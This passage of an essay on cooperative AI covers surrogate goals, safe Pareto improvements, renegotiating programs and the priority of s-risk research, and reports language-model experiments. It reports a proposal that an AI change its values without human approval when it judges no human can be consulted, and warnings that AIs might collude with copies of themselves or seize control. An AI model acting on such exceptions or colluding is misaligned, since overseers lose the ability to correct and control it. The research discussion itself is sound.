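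If Bob's agent cares equally about the two goals, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, so she might still choose the adverts. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. If carrying out the threat would then lose the threatener 1.9 units instead of 2, with the same chance of compliance, its average gain would rise from 5.2 to 5.24. A bigger advantage could make up for doubts about whether the goal is genuine. Bob could instead make his agent give in less often to the original threat, but a rival who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would then do more real harm.

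An AI system that cares about suffering might have a surrogate goal of preventing rivals from building some useless structure. A rival that carried out a threat to build it would waste matter and energy, but nobody would suffer. Building the structure would not satisfy a vengeful rival, which wants the suffering itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. Each of their 101 scenarios had three versions: an ordinary threat, an equivalent threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether it faces a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a new conversation that omits the original.

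The three-step procedure had fewer side effects than training. A side effect would be Bob's agent campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes, which Bob wouldn't want. When money might burn without anyone making a threat, the procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9 points.

The experiments used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and in early trials some never gave in to any threat until the researchers rewrote the prompt. The experiments also tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to switch. Every scenario offered a simple choice between giving in and refusing, but a real target might have other options. It might answer hostile adverts with its own adverts, for example, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

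### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play a game that leaves none of them worse off, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022. In their model, people have delegates play a game for them and cannot assign probabilities to how the delegates will play, but they can tell the delegates to play a different game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes such games as strategically equivalent to the original but with better payoffs. The delegates bargain as they would have anyway, and the parties needn't agree on what is fair or who would have won.

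A simulated war is another example. In the earlier dispute over a border region worth 100, A had a 0.6 chance of winning and each side would lose 15 by fighting. If they simulated the war and gave the region to the winner, A could expect 60 instead of the 45 it would expect from a real war, and B could expect 40 instead of 25. This could work even if B wrongly thought that A's chance was only 0.2, which would leave no division that suited both sides. B would then expect 80 from the simulation and 65 from a real war, so both sides would still prefer the simulation.

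Both sides would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to honour the result. If the simulation were detailed enough to contain sentient soldiers, it could also cause suffering.

DiGiovanni mentions the precedent of single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study a general form of this idea. The parties promise which real outcome will follow from each result of a token game, then play the game, and others can check afterwards whether the parties kept their promises.

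The parties might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its main example, two people let AI assistants choose a meeting time. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code, and the meeting takes place only if both choose the same time.

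| Assistants' choice | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, they won't agree on a meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore propose programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first bargains exactly as it would have without this ability. If that fails and the other program can also renegotiate, each lists outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one that appears on both lists.

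They prove that a player never expects to lose by using such a program, as long as the player is certain that others won't punish it for its willingness to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player also has reason to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least what they would get from their least favourite efficient outcome. In the example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and each person gets 1 from the slot they like less, so both can accept slot 3. This fallback gives the other side no more than it would get by yielding completely, so it doesn't reward stubbornness.

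The guarantee can be small. If two agents can divide 100 units in any way, each one's least favourite efficient outcome gives it nothing, so each is guaranteed only that it won't end up with a loss. If incompatible demands would otherwise lead to a war in which each lost 100 units, the fallback would prevent the war, but the agents could still waste everything they were trying to divide. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs will do no better than the guarantee.

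Their results also assume that each program can read the other's code exactly, that both sides know all the payoffs, and that they choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports in his agenda that unpublished work suggests the last assumption may be unnecessary. He also reports a flaw in the published procedure, which offers the fallback even to a program that bargains harder because the fallback exists. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this flaw, but he has not yet confirmed that formally.

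### Whether a threatener would accept

As with Yudkowsky's procedure for making concessions, one side may refuse to take part because making failure less harmful can encourage larger demands. In the earlier division of 100 units, suppose an agent is 80 per cent confident that its counterpart will ask for only 30. If each side would also lose 100 units in a clash, the agent does best to ask for 50. If a fallback removes that loss, it does best to ask for 70.

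An agent could reassure its counterpart by committing to make the same demand whether or not the counterpart takes part. DiGiovanni points out that this may not be enough. The agent might demand 60 per cent in both cases, yet have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse to take part. Researchers disagree about whether the counterpart should object to this.

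Surrogate goals may avoid the problem if people install them early enough. An agent that really cares about its surrogate goal suffers a loss, by its own standards, whenever someone carries out a threat against that goal, so it has no reason to become bolder. But if its owners set its demands before installing the goal, knowing that the goal would protect them, they could be as bold as they liked.

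A threatener in Alice's position can usually expect to gain as much from threatening the surrogate goal as from the original threat, so it has little reason to object. It might still refuse if it doubted that the surrogate goal was genuine or if it had already committed itself to the original threat.

### Using these methods without communication

Neither method requires the parties to communicate, but both require detailed knowledge. A distant threatener would have to work out that its target had a surrogate goal, and what that goal was. A threatener with only a rough model of the target might know that it hates suffering, but not which of many harmless things it has also learned to hate.

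This is harder still if the threatener is dealing with many agents at once. In the earlier example, it threatened 20 targets it couldn't tell apart and made a profit of 8 units because four complied. Suppose only two of those four shared a surrogate goal. By threatening that goal, the threatener would gain 20 units and lose 36, so it would do better to keep threatening suffering. Distant agents would therefore have to choose the same surrogate goal without discussing it. An evidential agent could treat its own choice of an obvious goal as evidence that similar agents would choose it too, but it isn't clear what the obvious goal would be.

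Programs that renegotiate never exchange messages, so distant agents might be able to use the same method by modelling each other. But to tell whether the other had raised its demands to exploit the fallback, each would have to predict what the other would have done in different circumstances, as well as what it will do. Systems that met at a border could try to check this by inspecting each other's code.

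### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Contact would also allow conditional disclosure. In the border dispute, A would reveal its hidden base only if B had already committed to a 60 to 40 division and to not using the information in an attack. B has good reason to agree. If the base exists and stays secret, B will go to war and can really expect only 25. If there is no base, A will have no proof to show, so B will have given nothing up. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents capable of conditional disclosure can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

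Two systems at a border might use this for forces that are close enough for both to inspect, but it would help less with distant reserves. Agents that never make contact cannot disclose anything to each other, so each can only infer the other's secrets.

### Avoiding early mistakes

Safe Pareto improvements are useless to AI systems that have already made commitments ruling them out. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments when they have time to consider alternatives. But waiting is also risky because, as in any commitment race, a rival may commit first. And people shouldn't delay surrogate goals if these work only when they come before other bargaining commitments.

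Rules meant to keep AI systems under human control could also remove useful options. If developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot consult any human. He thinks this exception would add very little risk, though the AI would have to judge for itself when it applied.

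Another proposal is to keep an AI system's decision theory open to revision. A system may not correct mistakes in its decision theory, because it would use that same theory to judge whether to change it. Developers could check whether training is pushing their models towards one theory, as it did with Kimi K2.6, and avoid binding later systems to any theory. But rivals can sometimes exploit an agent that is willing to revise its policy, as happened to the open-minded driver in the game of Chicken.

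The most cautious suggestion in Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* is that it might be good to stop early AI systems from thinking about distant agents until they and we are more competent. This could prevent hasty commitments and keep evidential agents from learning facts that reduce their influence over others. The restriction would be hard to enforce, since current models have already learned the main arguments from human writing. Finnveden also sees a reason to spread knowledge of ECL. A premature commitment is a gamble that could leave everyone worse off, so someone persuaded by ECL might be less willing to make one.

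Xu and Hubinger warned in 2021 that promoting acausal reasoning in AI systems could backfire. For example, developers might want a system to care only about its current task, so that it has no reason to plan against them. If it reasoned evidentially, it might help copies of itself, expecting them to help it too, and together they could do things that none of them had reason to do alone.

Finnveden would leave most decisions about ECL to future people and AI systems, who will know more about what other civilisations want. He therefore focuses on whether they will be able to make those decisions well, including when the AI systems are misaligned. A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might spare humanity and give it a solar system to live in, but only if some distant agents cared about preserving civilisations like ours. Such an AI might also trade with distant civilisations instead of fighting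 them.

Finnveden estimates that improving how misaligned AI systems treat aliens could be 1.5 to 10 times as valuable once we account for ECL, because ECL gives us a reason to count benefits to aliens' values as well as our own. Suppose a project is worth 1 unit by our values and 10 by theirs. If ECL justifies giving their values a tenth of the weight of our own, the project is worth 2 units instead of 1. He doubts that the right weight is above a half and describes all these ideas as speculative.

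### The dispute over priority

One reason to work on these problems now is how much is at stake. In the model of expanding civilisations, each civilisation ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, so a small change in how an AI system treats its neighbours could affect more beings than have ever lived on Earth. If Riché is right that other civilisations would take most of our space anyway, how Earth's AI systems behave becomes more important relative to whether they reach that space at all.

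However, in his guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst ones seem much less likely than human extinction. Someone who expects the long-term future to be very good might therefore do more good by helping humanity survive. He replies that preventing severe suffering is a relatively safe choice for people who are unsure about morality, because such suffering is bad on most moral views. Others argue that moral uncertainty is a reason to prioritise survival, since our descendants could then work out what matters. But our descendants might lose the chance to act on what they learned if AI systems took control, or if people spread through space too soon to coordinate.

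Few people seem to be working on these problems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, most of the group's current work falls under two agendas: safe Pareto improvements, and how language models develop personalities, including malicious ones. In its review of 2025, the group asked donors for $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. It has already published plans for its 2027 work on safe Pareto improvements.

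The same organisation helped pay for the tests of surrogate goals. Oesterheld had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the researchers free access to models. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose Sauerberg's work on safe Pareto improvements for the first seminar in a series by its fellows. DiGiovanni's agenda is mainly about negotiations between AI systems that humans could build, so even less work is probably going into preparing for aliens or distant agents.

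When few people work on a problem, the best opportunities may still be available. But there may be no good opportunities, or people with other aims may already be pursuing them. For example, DiGiovanni notes that reducing political polarisation might also reduce s-risks, and many people work on that for other reasons.

Another objection is that later AI systems will understand these problems much better than we do. DiGiovanni accepts that systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without our help. If that were 90 per cent likely, preparation could raise the chance by at most 10 percentage points. He still thinks preparation is worth attempting because so much is at stake, and because early systems might make hasty commitments that their wiser successors couldn't undo. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements,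 even with a lot of background. These reasons support keeping options open, but they don't show that people need to settle the theory now.

We also can't easily predict how our actions today would affect a meeting with an alien civilisation hundreds of millions of years from now. Events in between could cancel or reverse the effect. The guide to s-risks argues that some changes may last. If an AI system takes control and fixes its goals, people only need to predict how their actions will influence those goals, not everything that follows. People could also aim to leave later generations better able to prevent suffering.

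But we would need to know which goals and dispositions are safer, and both evidential reasoning and concern for suffering have dangers as well as benefits. We might therefore make a lasting change without knowing whether it helped.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, gives a reason to put nearer problems first. In one version of its proposal, people set aside everyone for whom they cannot tell which option would be best, and decide by the effects on everyone else. Beings who might live near a distant border would probably be set aside. The main objection is that this method can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The paper is notable because three of its four authors also developed the theory of renegotiation.

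Critics can also point out that conflict between AI systems on Earth is nearer and better understood. Researchers can test how today's models negotiate without assuming anything about aliens or the size of the universe. Much of this research would also be useful in encounters with alien civilisations. A system that had learned to avoid rash commitments and accept surrogate threats could do the same with a civilisation from another galaxy.

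Research aimed at conflict on Earth might miss a single AI system that took control of the planet before it had any serious rivals. Its developers might never have tested how it bargains with an equal, and it would have had no chance to learn from smaller disputes before it met an equal in space. People would have to deliberately prepare it for other civilisations, unless it prepared itself before making any binding commitments.
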